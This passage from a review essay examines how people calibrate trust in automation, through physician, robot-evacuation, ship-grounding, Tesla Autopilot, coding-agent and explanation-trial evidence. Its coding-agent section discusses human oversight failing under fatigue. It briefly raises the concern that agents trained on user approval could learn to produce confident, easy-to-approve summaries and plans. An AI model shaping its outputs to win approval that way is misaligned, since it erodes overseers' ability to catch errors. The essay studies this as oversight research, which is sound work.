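| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

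In the first experiment, the physicians' choices produced evidence that seemed to support the labels. Because they treated more of the patients labeled "high sensitivity", about 19 of those 30 patients would be expected to recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30. Only comparing treated patients across the two labels would have exposed the error. In the second experiment, equal shares of both groups recovered, but a physician who counted only recoveries among treated patients would still have seen about 16 in one group and 8 in the other.

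Vinas and colleagues conclude that the physicians believed in a useless drug. Part of that result may come from how the physicians understood "effectiveness". The researchers define it as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it, but a physician could reasonably take it to mean the share of treated patients who recover. That share was 70 percent in both experiments, close to the ratings from the "high sensitivity" group. This reading does not explain why the other group's ratings were about 20 points lower.

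The gap between the ratings suggests that the physicians didn't notice the labels were wrong. A physician who had noticed the error but followed the AI's classification out of caution would have treated the groups differently but still rated the drug equally effective in both.

Vinas and colleagues consider that the physicians may have been sensible to defer to the AI. Physicians learn to work within established classifications unless they have a strong reason to depart from them, and these physicians knew nothing about the disease or how the AI had been tested. But Vinas and colleagues argue that at least the ratings should have reflected the recoveries.

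It is less clear that trust in AI caused this pattern. The experiments had no comparison group that received labels from another source, and an earlier study found the same pattern among members of the public when the labels were not described as an AI's. In the first experiment, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels more closely.

### Following a robot that had just failed

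People may also follow a system after seeing it fail. In the main experiment of *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers to a conference room. For half of them, it entered the wrong room and circled before finding the right one. Artificial smoke then filled the corridor and set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door through which the volunteers had come in, and all 26 followed it.

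Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes further variants, which brought the total to 42 volunteers. In one, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter told the volunteers that it had broken down, but they still followed it in the emergency. People questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

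These volunteers could hardly have missed the failure, but it did not change what they did. The researchers suggest that this was because the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. The sign on its side may also have contributed. A robot that is bad at finding meeting rooms might still be able to find the emergency exits, and Lee and See describe information about a system's purpose as one basis of trust. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* suggests that the volunteers may instead have felt safe, been polite, or thought that they had to follow the robot to complete the study. In those cases, following it would be weak evidence of trust.

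The experiment also cannot show whether the earlier failure lowered trust, because everyone followed the robot. Any loss of trust was too small to change their behaviour, or something else outweighed it. A result of 13 out of 13 also does not prove that a bad record never matters. If a fifth of people would refuse to follow a robot they had seen fail, a group of 13 would still contain no refusals about 5 percent of the time. In an earlier virtual task, *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015) found a significant loss of trust after a robot guide failed once.

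### One fault and several components

When a system has several components, people must also work out which ones to trust less. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people monitor two gauges while steering a simulated drone. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to form a single impression of both aids, which Keller and Rice call system-wide trust. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, describe later experiments with four and eight gauges with the same result. False alarms spread distrust to other aids more than missed faults did.

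If people based their trust in each component on the average reliability of all the components, they would overtrust a faulty one more in a larger system. Suppose one aid is right 70 percent of the time and the others are always right. With two aids, the average is 85 percent, so people would overtrust the faulty aid by 15 points and undertrust the good one by 15. With eight aids, the average is about 96 percent, so they would overtrust the faulty aid by 26 points and undertrust each good one by only 4.

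Rice and colleagues also asked people to imagine failures. In one survey, 94 people read about a flight, and some read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. In another, 120 people read about a trip in a rental car, and some read that the car had given a false low-fuel warning. Those who read about a failure reported less trust in the faulty device and in unrelated devices, such as the landing gear or the antilock brakes. The loss was greater among people who said they felt negative when automation failed, but age, gender and income did not predict the size of the loss.

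Some of this spread is reasonable. Suppose one rental car in ten is badly maintained, and the warning light gives false warnings in 20 percent of those cars but only 1 percent of the rest. A false warning then raises the probability that the car is badly maintained from 10 to 69 percent, which is a good reason to doubt the brakes. Participants in the gauge experiments had less reason to judge one aid by another, because they could watch each aid directly.

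Muir and Moray's operators did not extend their distrust to an independent component. This result may differ from that of the gauge experiments because Muir and Moray's components did different jobs, whereas the aids in the gauge experiments looked alike. Either way, a usage log can be misleading. For example, a driver who turns off lane-keeping may be reacting to a fault in the parking sensors.

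### Stable records and sudden failures

Systems fail far more often in these experiments than most do in ordinary use. Three quarters of the recordings in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment came from blocks in which the AI was right at most 60 percent of the time. If a system works as advertised for months, someone who relies on its record will be well calibrated for nearly all of that time and will save the effort of checking.

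Reacting quickly to recent outcomes makes estimates of reliability less accurate when reliability is constant. In Strickland and colleagues' condition with a constant reliability of 75 percent, the fitted weights averaged 0.44 for the fast average and 0.01 for the slow one. After many cases, a running average with the larger weight would typically be wrong by 23 percentage points, compared with 3 for the smaller weight. Strickland and colleagues argue that a strong response to recent outcomes is useful where reliability shifts, for example after an attack on the system.

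Abrupt failures are the easiest to detect. Suppose a user learns after each case whether the system was right, and wants odds of 20 to 1 that its reliability has dropped from 90 percent to a specific lower level. Detecting a drop to zero takes two cases. A drop to 60 percent takes about ten on average, and a drop to 80 percent takes nearly 70. Laboratory experiments may therefore exaggerate how often people face a failing system and understate how hard it is to notice a gradual decline.

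In a virtual-reality experiment, *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), participants judged a robot's reliability before they had seen enough of its work to do so. Marusich, Files and colleagues note in *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts* that most studies of how trust changes have used systems of constant reliability. They warn that when reliability fluctuates rapidly, even a moderate lag in trust could lead to growing miscalibration.

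Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions, because they can monitor a system across many patients. One physician might need months to collect 70 cases with a confirmed diagnosis, but a hospital that pools all its physicians' cases could do so much sooner.

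## Accidents and usage records from deployed systems

Systems in ordinary use fail less often than systems in experiments, so people have much longer to get used to them working. Accident reports and usage records show what people do after months or years of mostly reliable operation, but seldom what those people expected of the system.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island. It was 17 nautical miles from where its officers believed it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

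The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traced the error to a loose GPS antenna cable. The cable separated about an hour after departure, and the receiver lost its satellite signal. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading and does not account for drift. It chirped for one second and displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The autopilot's software did not check whether the receiver had marked its data as invalid, so it kept steering by the estimates while wind and sea pushed the ship off course for about 33 hours.

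The autopilot had a loud alarm that should have caught this. It sounded if the autopilot's own dead reckoning differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations used the same compass and speed data and gave essentially the same answer. Their errors were almost perfectly correlated, so the second estimate added nothing to the first.

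The officers also plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver. A separate Loran-C receiver, which used radio stations on land, showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 that day and found their positions about a mile apart. The real difference by then was probably well over ten miles, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

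A drift of 17 miles in 33 hours is about half a mile an hour. The navigator expected the two receivers to differ by up to a mile in the open sea near Bermuda, so an alarm comparing them would have needed a threshold above one mile. With a two-mile threshold and a steady drift, it would have sounded within about six hours, more than a day before the grounding.

The crew also failed to use other cues on the last evening. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The target was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one, and glare from the setting sun kept him from checking by eye. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead,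 but he took no action. A depth alarm could have warned him perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still on its harbour setting of zero.

The NTSB suggests that the officers may have thought a second source unnecessary because GPS had proved reliable over 3½ years, although the ship had been in service for only three years. That record was good evidence of the receiver's reliability only when it had a satellite signal. During earlier GPS faults, the map on the radar display had jumped about and the alarm had usually gone off, so the crew had some reason to take a steady map and a silent alarm as signs that all was well. Physicians in the experiment with a failing AI could notice that it kept disagreeing with them, whereas these officers saw little that contradicted the map until the last few hours.

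Overtrust is probably part of the explanation, but the second officer may have made his false report either because he believed the GPS or because he was unwilling to admit to the captain that he had missed a buoy. The NTSB also blamed poor training and the equipment's design, neither of which depends on how much anyone trusted the equipment.

Hindsight makes the missed cues look more obvious than they were, and the NTSB made some allowance for this. Fishermen had tried to radio a cruise ship in the area before the grounding, but they gave a position about 17 miles from where the second officer thought he was, and the NTSB considered it reasonable that he did not answer. Accident reports also leave out the voyages on which a crew neglected the second receiver and reached port safely. One grounding shows that a good record can mislead a crew for a day and a half, but not how often that happens.

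### What steering torque can and cannot show

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control with automatic steering and requires a driver to supervise it constantly. The cars checked for this supervision mainly by measuring torque, the turning force of a hand on the steering wheel. A driver can supply that force while reading a phone, and a driver who is watching the road but holding the wheel lightly may supply too little. Torque is therefore only a partial measure of engagement in driving, and it does not measure trust.

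The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, a Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. The NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that drivers crashed while meeting Tesla's own criteria for driver engagement. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes for which investigators could work out this time, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers did not brake or did so less than a second before impact.

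These figures are strong evidence that torque was a poor guide to whether drivers were watching the road, but weaker evidence that drivers trusted the system too much. NHTSA argues that the name "Autopilot" may lead drivers to overtrust the system, and The Washington Times (2024) quotes its finding of a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. But late braking doesn't show what a driver expected. People also look at their phones in cars with no automation, and the crash review had no comparison group of manual drivers.

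Torque was even harder to interpret because turning the wheel too hard switched off automatic steering while leaving cruise control on. NHTSA identified 111 crashes in which drivers appeared to have switched off the steering this way without meaning to or without noticing. The wheel also resisted small corrections, which NHTSA thought could discourage drivers from helping to steer. A driver who had little trust in Autopilot and tried to help it steer might therefore have ended up switching off automatic steering.

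How much trust Autopilot deserved is also uncertain. Tesla received automatic reports mainly of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that US police report. NHTSA therefore did not rely on a simple comparison of crash rates between Tesla and other manufacturers. Without a reliable crash rate for each kind of road, nobody could say how much a particular driver over- or undertrusted the system.

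In December 2023, Tesla recalled all cars with Autopilot. By January 2026 it had applied the remedy to 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 vehicles, or 98.8 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't show whether drivers now watch the road. NHTSA opened a further inquiry in April 2024 because remedied cars were still crashing, and it appears not to have closed it. In March 2026, NHTSA also moved its separate investigation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious driver-assistance system, to a stage that typically precedes a recall. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that this investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

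### Drivers over four weeks

Field studies record ordinary driving, so they don't select for failures as accident records do. In the best known, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent cars to 20 volunteers (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2020) in the Boston area and filmed them at the wheel. Some of the cars were Volvos with Pilot Assist, which keeps the car centred in its lane and at a set distance from the one ahead. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged if they were handling electronics or had taken their hands off the wheel.

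The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that took part in the study, reports in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* that drivers at first showed little or no difference between manual and automated driving. After a month with Pilot Assist, they were more than twice as likely to be disengaged as at the start. Reagan says in Hagerty's *Study highlights the dangers of partially autonomous cars* that by then drivers were over 12 times as likely to drive hands-free with Pilot Assist as when driving manually.

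These multiples may overstate the change, because the researchers seem to have estimated odds. If a behaviour takes up 30 percent of driving time, doubling its odds raises that share to 46 percent, about one and a half times as much.

The later study *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* used the same approach with 29 Volvo drivers in three groups, but did not find the same growth in every group. In one group, drivers were about as likely to do other things in the first two weeks with Pilot Assist as in the last two, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. But they were distracted more than 30 percent of the time throughout, a problem that a researcher looking only for change over time would have missed.

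IIHS also followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They drove more than 12,000 miles with the system on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. Fast Company Middle East reports that they responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel, which mostly stopped the warnings from escalating. IIHS president David Harkey said that drivers will nudge the wheel every few seconds if they learn from the car that this counts as paying attention. Drivers therefore learned to produce the signal the car monitored, which made it a worse indicator of attention.

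Drivers who disengage from driving more after a month may trust the system more, which would fit the rise in questionnaire scores over two months in the cruise-control study. They may also have learned where the system works well. If they look away only on straight, empty roads, their behaviour matches the system's capability quite closely, although Autopilot and Pilot Assist require supervision there too. Monthly totals cannot show whether drivers look away only on those roads or on every road.

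A month is also too short to learn about rare failures. The Tesla drivers averaged about 860 miles each with Autopilot on. If the system made a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles, a hypothetical rate, about 92 percent of such drivers would finish the month without encountering one, and the system would seem perfect from their own experience.

### Approvals and interruptions of a coding agent

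Software developers can approve each of a coding agent's actions, or let it work without asking and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how this choice changes as people gain experience with Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) among people with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent among experienced users.

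Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop checking every step but keep watching. This is plausible, but the change of mode alone could explain part of the rise in interruptions. Someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing the next one, so they have less need to interrupt. If users interrupted 1 percent of turns when approving by hand and 21 percent when approving automatically, the shift from 20 to 40 percent automatic sessions would by itself raise interruptions from 5 to 9 percent, assuming sessions of equal length. The real difference is probably not that wide, so the change of mode probably doesn't explain the whole rise, but it could explain some of it without users becoming more watchful.

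Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than doubt. In Anthropic's sample, 32 percent of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped the agent because they already had what they needed.

Counting interruptions also misses most objections. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that Claude Code users interrupted 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. But they pushed back after roughly 46 percent of prompts, even when the agent wrote all the code. These users were not passive, but they could object only to problems they had noticed.

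Experienced users may use automatic approval more because they know which jobs the agent does well, write clearer instructions and keep backups that make mistakes easy to undo. The agent may also have improved, which would make greater reliance sensible. Among Anthropic's staff, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

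Less checking could equally reflect overtrust, if users miss errors because they rarely check and then take the lack of visible errors as a reason to check even less. The same person's trust may be justified for one task and excessive for another. For example, a developer might be right to approve small edits automatically but then leave the same setting on while the agent changes a live database. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need the agent's error rate on each kind of work and the user's expectations about it. Usage logs contain neither, because they record only reliance.

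The average rate of automatic approval can rise without any user changing their behaviour. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and the other 80 never do. If 50 of the cautious users stop using the product, 20 of the remaining 50 approve automatically, and the rate has doubled to 40 percent. Following the same people over time would remove this problem. The logs have since become harder to interpret because on 14 August 2026 Anthropic began changing the default for new sessions on most of its plans to a mode in which a program screens the agent's actions. In the logs, users who never open the settings now look the same as users who chose to stop approving actions by hand.

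### When approval stops being a check

Users who approve by hand accept 97 percent of permission requests but reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic infers from the first figure that many people click without reading, but the approval rate alone cannot establish this. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of all commands, and a reviewer who never read anything would approve 100 percent.

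Counts of ordinary approvals cannot show whether people would refuse a dangerous command. Anthropic tested this by having 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The share was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Those who saw the command late may also have differed from the others in ways other than fatigue.

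Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents can tire people within a session and that long use weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. Developers who write less code get less practice at spotting faults in it, and they lose track of what the agent is doing as they move from taking part to watching. They then rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. The argument extends Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

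If Mitchell and colleagues are right, calibrated trust is not enough for safe oversight. A developer may know exactly how often an agent fails and still be unable to recognise the failures. The records would also become more misleading over time, because an overseer who misses more errors records fewer of them. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often treat users' approval as a sign of success when training and evaluating agents. Training could then favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve without much thought.

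Their position paper reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation, studies of chatbots or developers' own accounts, and none of it comes from tracking people who oversee agents for long enough to show a decline in their skills. The testers' results fit fatigue, which a break might cure, better than a lasting loss of skill. Anthropic's usage data also don't fit well with a simple decline in attention, since experienced users interrupt more often.

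Mitchell and colleagues expect the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to follow a plan of many steps as the agent carries it out. This is a good reason to expect agents to be harder to oversee, but it does not show that people get worse at overseeing them with practice. To test that, researchers would need to give the same developers work containing planted errors over many months, along with some tasks to do unaided.

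Organisations could collect some of this evidence themselves. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers spend longer on more complex work. If people disagree with an agent less often, the agent may have improved or they may have stopped checking its work, and short reviews of difficult plans suggest the second explanation. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and planting wrong proposals that the system blocks before they take effect. If approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the organisation's policy allows. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behaviour to score well. Like the Tesla drivers who nudged the wheel, a reviewer who knows that quick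 approvals look bad can wait before clicking.

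## Trials of giving people better information about reliability

Reviewers may approve an AI system's mistakes because they are careless or because they cannot tell which outputs are wrong. Designers can try to help them tell by stating how accurate the system is, showing its confidence in each answer, explaining its reasoning, disclosing its weaknesses or letting users practise on its errors. They can also have users commit to their own answer before seeing the system's.

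Microsoft's *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (2024) defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones, so a trial of any remedy has to measure both. In an invented example, a system answers 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and its users accept 90 percent of its correct answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones. Their final answers are right 80 percent of the time. A warning that makes users warier of all the system's answers might lower the two acceptance rates to 80 and 50 percent. Users would then accept fewer errors, but they would also reject more correct answers, and their final answers would be right only 74 percent of the time. An experimenter who counted only accepted errors would report that the warning worked.

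### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

The simplest remedy is to tell people how often the system is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of performance as a possible defence against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contrary information. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 trial in which people who knew how reliable a combat identification aid was relied on it more than people who did not. That is an improvement only if the extra reliance was mainly in cases the aid got right.

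In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of case. They asked 272 people in the United States to judge whether individuals earned more than $80,000 a year, using details such as age, education and weekly working hours. One group worked alone. The other four had advice from an AI model that was right in 80 percent of cases. Three of these four were also told about its reliability: one group saw its overall accuracy, another its confidence in each prediction, and the third both its overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar individuals. After ten practice cases, everyone judged 40 more for a bonus.

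The researchers decided who counted as similar by training a second model, a decision tree, to predict where the first would go wrong. The tree sorts people through a series of questions about their details, and those who reach the same endpoint form a group. The participant saw the share of that group for whom the first model had been right, for example 82.5 percent. Two people therefore count as similar if they share the characteristics that help to predict the first model's mistakes, even if they differ in other ways.

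A figure of this kind allows trust to have what Lee and See call specificity. For example, a user can trust the model about salaried employees and doubt it about the self-employed, whereas the overall figure is the same for everyone. But the tree told right predictions from wrong ones with only 66 percent accuracy, the best the researchers could achieve.

The model gave wrong advice in eight of the 40 cases. Behzad and colleagues chose these so that in four of them the confidence score and the similar-case figure were both below 80 percent, which hinted at the error, and in the other four both were misleadingly high. Applying their published statistical models to a roughly average participant gives these approximate rates:

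| Information given with the advice | Average score | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed, figures low | Wrong advice followed, figures high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 93% | 62% | 85% |
| Overall accuracy | 79.6% | 94% | 70% | 88% |
| Confidence score | 82.5% | 96% | 50% | 94% |
| Accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 97% | 48% | 91% |

The last two columns refer to figures that the first two groups did not see. Stating the model's overall accuracy raised the odds that people followed right advice by 32 percent and wrong advice by 33 percent, though only the first increase was significant. Their scores barely changed. They may also have had little to learn from the stated accuracy, because everyone found out after each case whether they had answered correctly and could have worked out the model's accuracy themselves.

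Both case-specific figures roughly doubled the odds of following right advice. They also made people more sceptical of wrong advice when the figures were low and less sceptical when the figures were high, so the overall change in reliance on wrong advice was small and not significant. In this experiment, people benefited mainly by rejecting good advice less often. A system that gave misleading figures for fewer than half of its errors should produce a larger benefit.

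Both case-specific groups scored significantly higher than the people who worked alone (78.0 percent), but the researchers recruited the people who worked alone separately, which makes that comparison less certain. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the similar-case group's 2.5-point advantage over people who saw only the advice could easily be chance (p of about 0.14). The evidence for the confidence group's 3.5-point advantage is a little stronger (p of about 0.04). The model alone would have scored 80 percent.

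*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang et al., 2026), an article for physicians, draws on the same experiment to argue that clinical systems should report their performance on cases resembling the current one. It contrasts this with a stated overall accuracy, which did not improve decisions. The experiment's scores support that contrast, although confidence scores did at least as well as similar-case figures. The article also describes the similar-case figure as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident, which fits the original results poorly. People who saw the figure had 88 percent higher odds of following confidently wrong advice than people who saw the advice alone. They followed it slightly less often than people who saw confidence scores, but that difference was not significant.

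Hospitals that want to report accuracy on similar cases would have to choose how narrowly to define "similar". Narrower groups are more informative about the patient at hand but contain fewer past cases. With 25 past cases and an accuracy of 80 percent, the estimate has a standard error of 8 percentage points. The past cases should also be ones the model was not trained on. Behzad and colleagues' income model was right about 90 percent of the people in its training data but only 80 percent of new people.

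### Why a confidence score has to be accurate

A stated overall accuracy is in effect a confidence score that is the same for every answer, so even when it is true, it gives users no reason to accept one answer and reject another. A useful score has to be higher when the system is right than when it is wrong.

Responding sensibly to confidence scores can do harm if the scores are bad, as an invented example shows. A system is right 80 percent of the time and marks two thirds of its answers "high confidence" and the rest "low". Its user, who is right 70 percent of the time unaided, follows the high-confidence answers and relies on their own judgment for the rest. If high-confidence answers are right 95 percent of the time and low-confidence ones 50 percent, the user ends up right in 87 percent of cases, better than either could do alone. If the labels are meaningless and both kinds of answer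 are right 80 percent of the time, the same strategy yields 77 percent, less than the 80 percent the user would get by following every answer.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested how the confidence attached to advice affects people's accuracy, using 184 participants and 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right half the time. In eight puzzles, the confidence matched the advice's correctness (high when it was right, low when it was wrong). In seven it was the reverse, and in five it was medium. Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence matched its correctness and by 2 points when it did not.

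The published odds show where the difference came from. When people had answered wrongly and then received right advice, about 65 percent switched to the correct answer if the advice was given with high confidence, compared with 14 percent if it was given with low confidence. When people had answered correctly and then received wrong advice, about 32 percent ended up wrong if the confidence was high and 12 percent if it was low. In these puzzles, unjustified doubt therefore did more harm than unjustified certainty. A trial that measured only overreliance would miss the harm from unjustified doubt.

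Real scores lie between these extremes, since no system can identify exactly which of its answers are wrong. Each puzzle also came with the same advice and label every time, so differences between the puzzles may have contributed to the results. Because everyone saw labels, the experiment cannot show whether an ordinary score is better than none. On that question, *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that adding confidence levels to an AI's suggestions brought people's reliance closer to the AI's correctness, while showing the AI's detailed reasoning did not immediately change their reliance.

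### Explanations that helped on one task

Explanations are supposed to let users check an AI's answer by checking the reasons for it. Early trials often found that people did better with explained advice than alone. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) points out that the AI in those trials was usually much more accurate than the people, and would have done better on its own than with them. In that setting, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often raises their scores, whether or not they can spot its errors. The paper's own experiments used tasks on which people and AI together outperformed either alone. On those tasks, explanations helped no more than displaying the AI's confidence.

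In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared explanations with probabilities on visual puzzles and on logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. In the puzzles, people choose the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. Each condition had 20 university students, and each student had ten problems. The researchers chose the problems so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. They counted how often students accepted the AI's right answers and how often they rejected a wrong answer and found the correct one.

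| Problem | What students saw with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Recovery from errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzle | AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzle | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
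| LSAT | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, students who saw probabilities recovered from errors on 30 of 80 opportunities, compared with 13 of 80 for those who saw explanations. The paper included this contrast when it first appeared in April 2026. In a later revision, Cohen and colleagues report that neither recovery (p = .055) nor acceptance of right answers differed significantly across the four kinds of support they tried on these puzzles. Because the groups were small and the researchers did not calculate in advance how many students they needed, the result leaves open whether probabilities help.

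A significant difference would also have been hard to interpret. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, and the probabilities from a program built for such puzzles. The two make different mistakes, so the researchers selected the puzzles separately for each. Recovery also depends on the ability to solve the puzzles, because someone who rightly rejected the AI's answer but then chose another wrong panel did not count as having recovered. Students without AI solved only 24.6 percent of the puzzles.

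On the LSAT questions, students who saw the AI's explanations accepted more of its right answers and recovered from more of its errors than any other group, and they were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60 percent. This is what a remedy for miscalibration should achieve, though they still failed to correct more than half of the errors. Their advantage in accuracy was statistically significant. The evidence on recovery is less certain, because the paper gives identical test results for recovery and accuracy, which may be a copying mistake.

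The probabilities helped little on the LSAT questions, probably because they were inaccurate. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 how confident it was in each option, it often gave very high figures for wrong answers, so the figures could not be used to find its errors. On the visual puzzles the probabilities were more spread out, and students seem to have used them too little. A simple rule that accepted the AI's answer whenever its top option led the next by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise kept the student's answer, would have scored 69.5 percent, compared with the students' 60.5. The gain would have come entirely from accepting more of the AI's right answers, because the rule would have recovered from slightly fewer of the AI's errors than the students did (31.2 percent against 37.5). However, the researchers calculated these results from the same 20 students' responses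 and have not tested the rule on anyone else.

The difference between the two problems may be due to how easy an explanation is to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five earlier experiments with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A student can compare a sentence about an LSAT argument with the argument itself, but has to translate a verbal account of a visual pattern back into shapes, which is much of the work of solving the puzzle. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar, but their two experiments also differed in the AI, the quality of the explanations and the probabilities, so the experiments cannot isolate the cause.

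Expertise can also make checking easier. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which people without medical training trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, while the explanations did not mislead clinicians. The study's lead author, Orson Xu, warns that the people who could gain most from AI are often the most likely to follow it when it is wrong.

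An explanation that people cannot check may still reassure them. In a smaller experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students answered visual puzzles in three stages. They were right 37.0 percent of the time on their own, 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 percent after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. A designer who asked only about confidence would have concluded that the explanations helped.

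### Disclosing weaknesses and practising on errors

Users can also learn about a system's weaknesses before they start using it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 British adults and an AI that assesses skin lesions for melanoma. Participants first read one of five introductions. One had no examples, one showed predictions the AI was confident about, one showed predictions it was unsure of, and one showed both. The fifth also disclosed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could change the prediction a great deal.

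Participants then went through 15 cases. For each one, they saw the AI's melanoma score, a reliability score based on how closely the image resembled the AI's training data, and a map of the image areas that had most influenced the AI. They rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy. The researchers measured calibration as the distance between these ratings and six measures of the AI's performance, such as its accuracy on the cases the participant had seen.

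Disclosing the weakness was the only introduction that reliably affected calibration, and the effect was small. Compared with no examples, it significantly affected trust ratings for three of the six performance measures and accuracy estimates for four. The introductions accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in calibration, whereas the set of cases a participant happened to receive accounted for more than 30 percent. Scores on a general trust questionnaire did not differ once the researchers allowed for how trusting participants were to begin with. Calibration did not appear to improve over the 15 cases.

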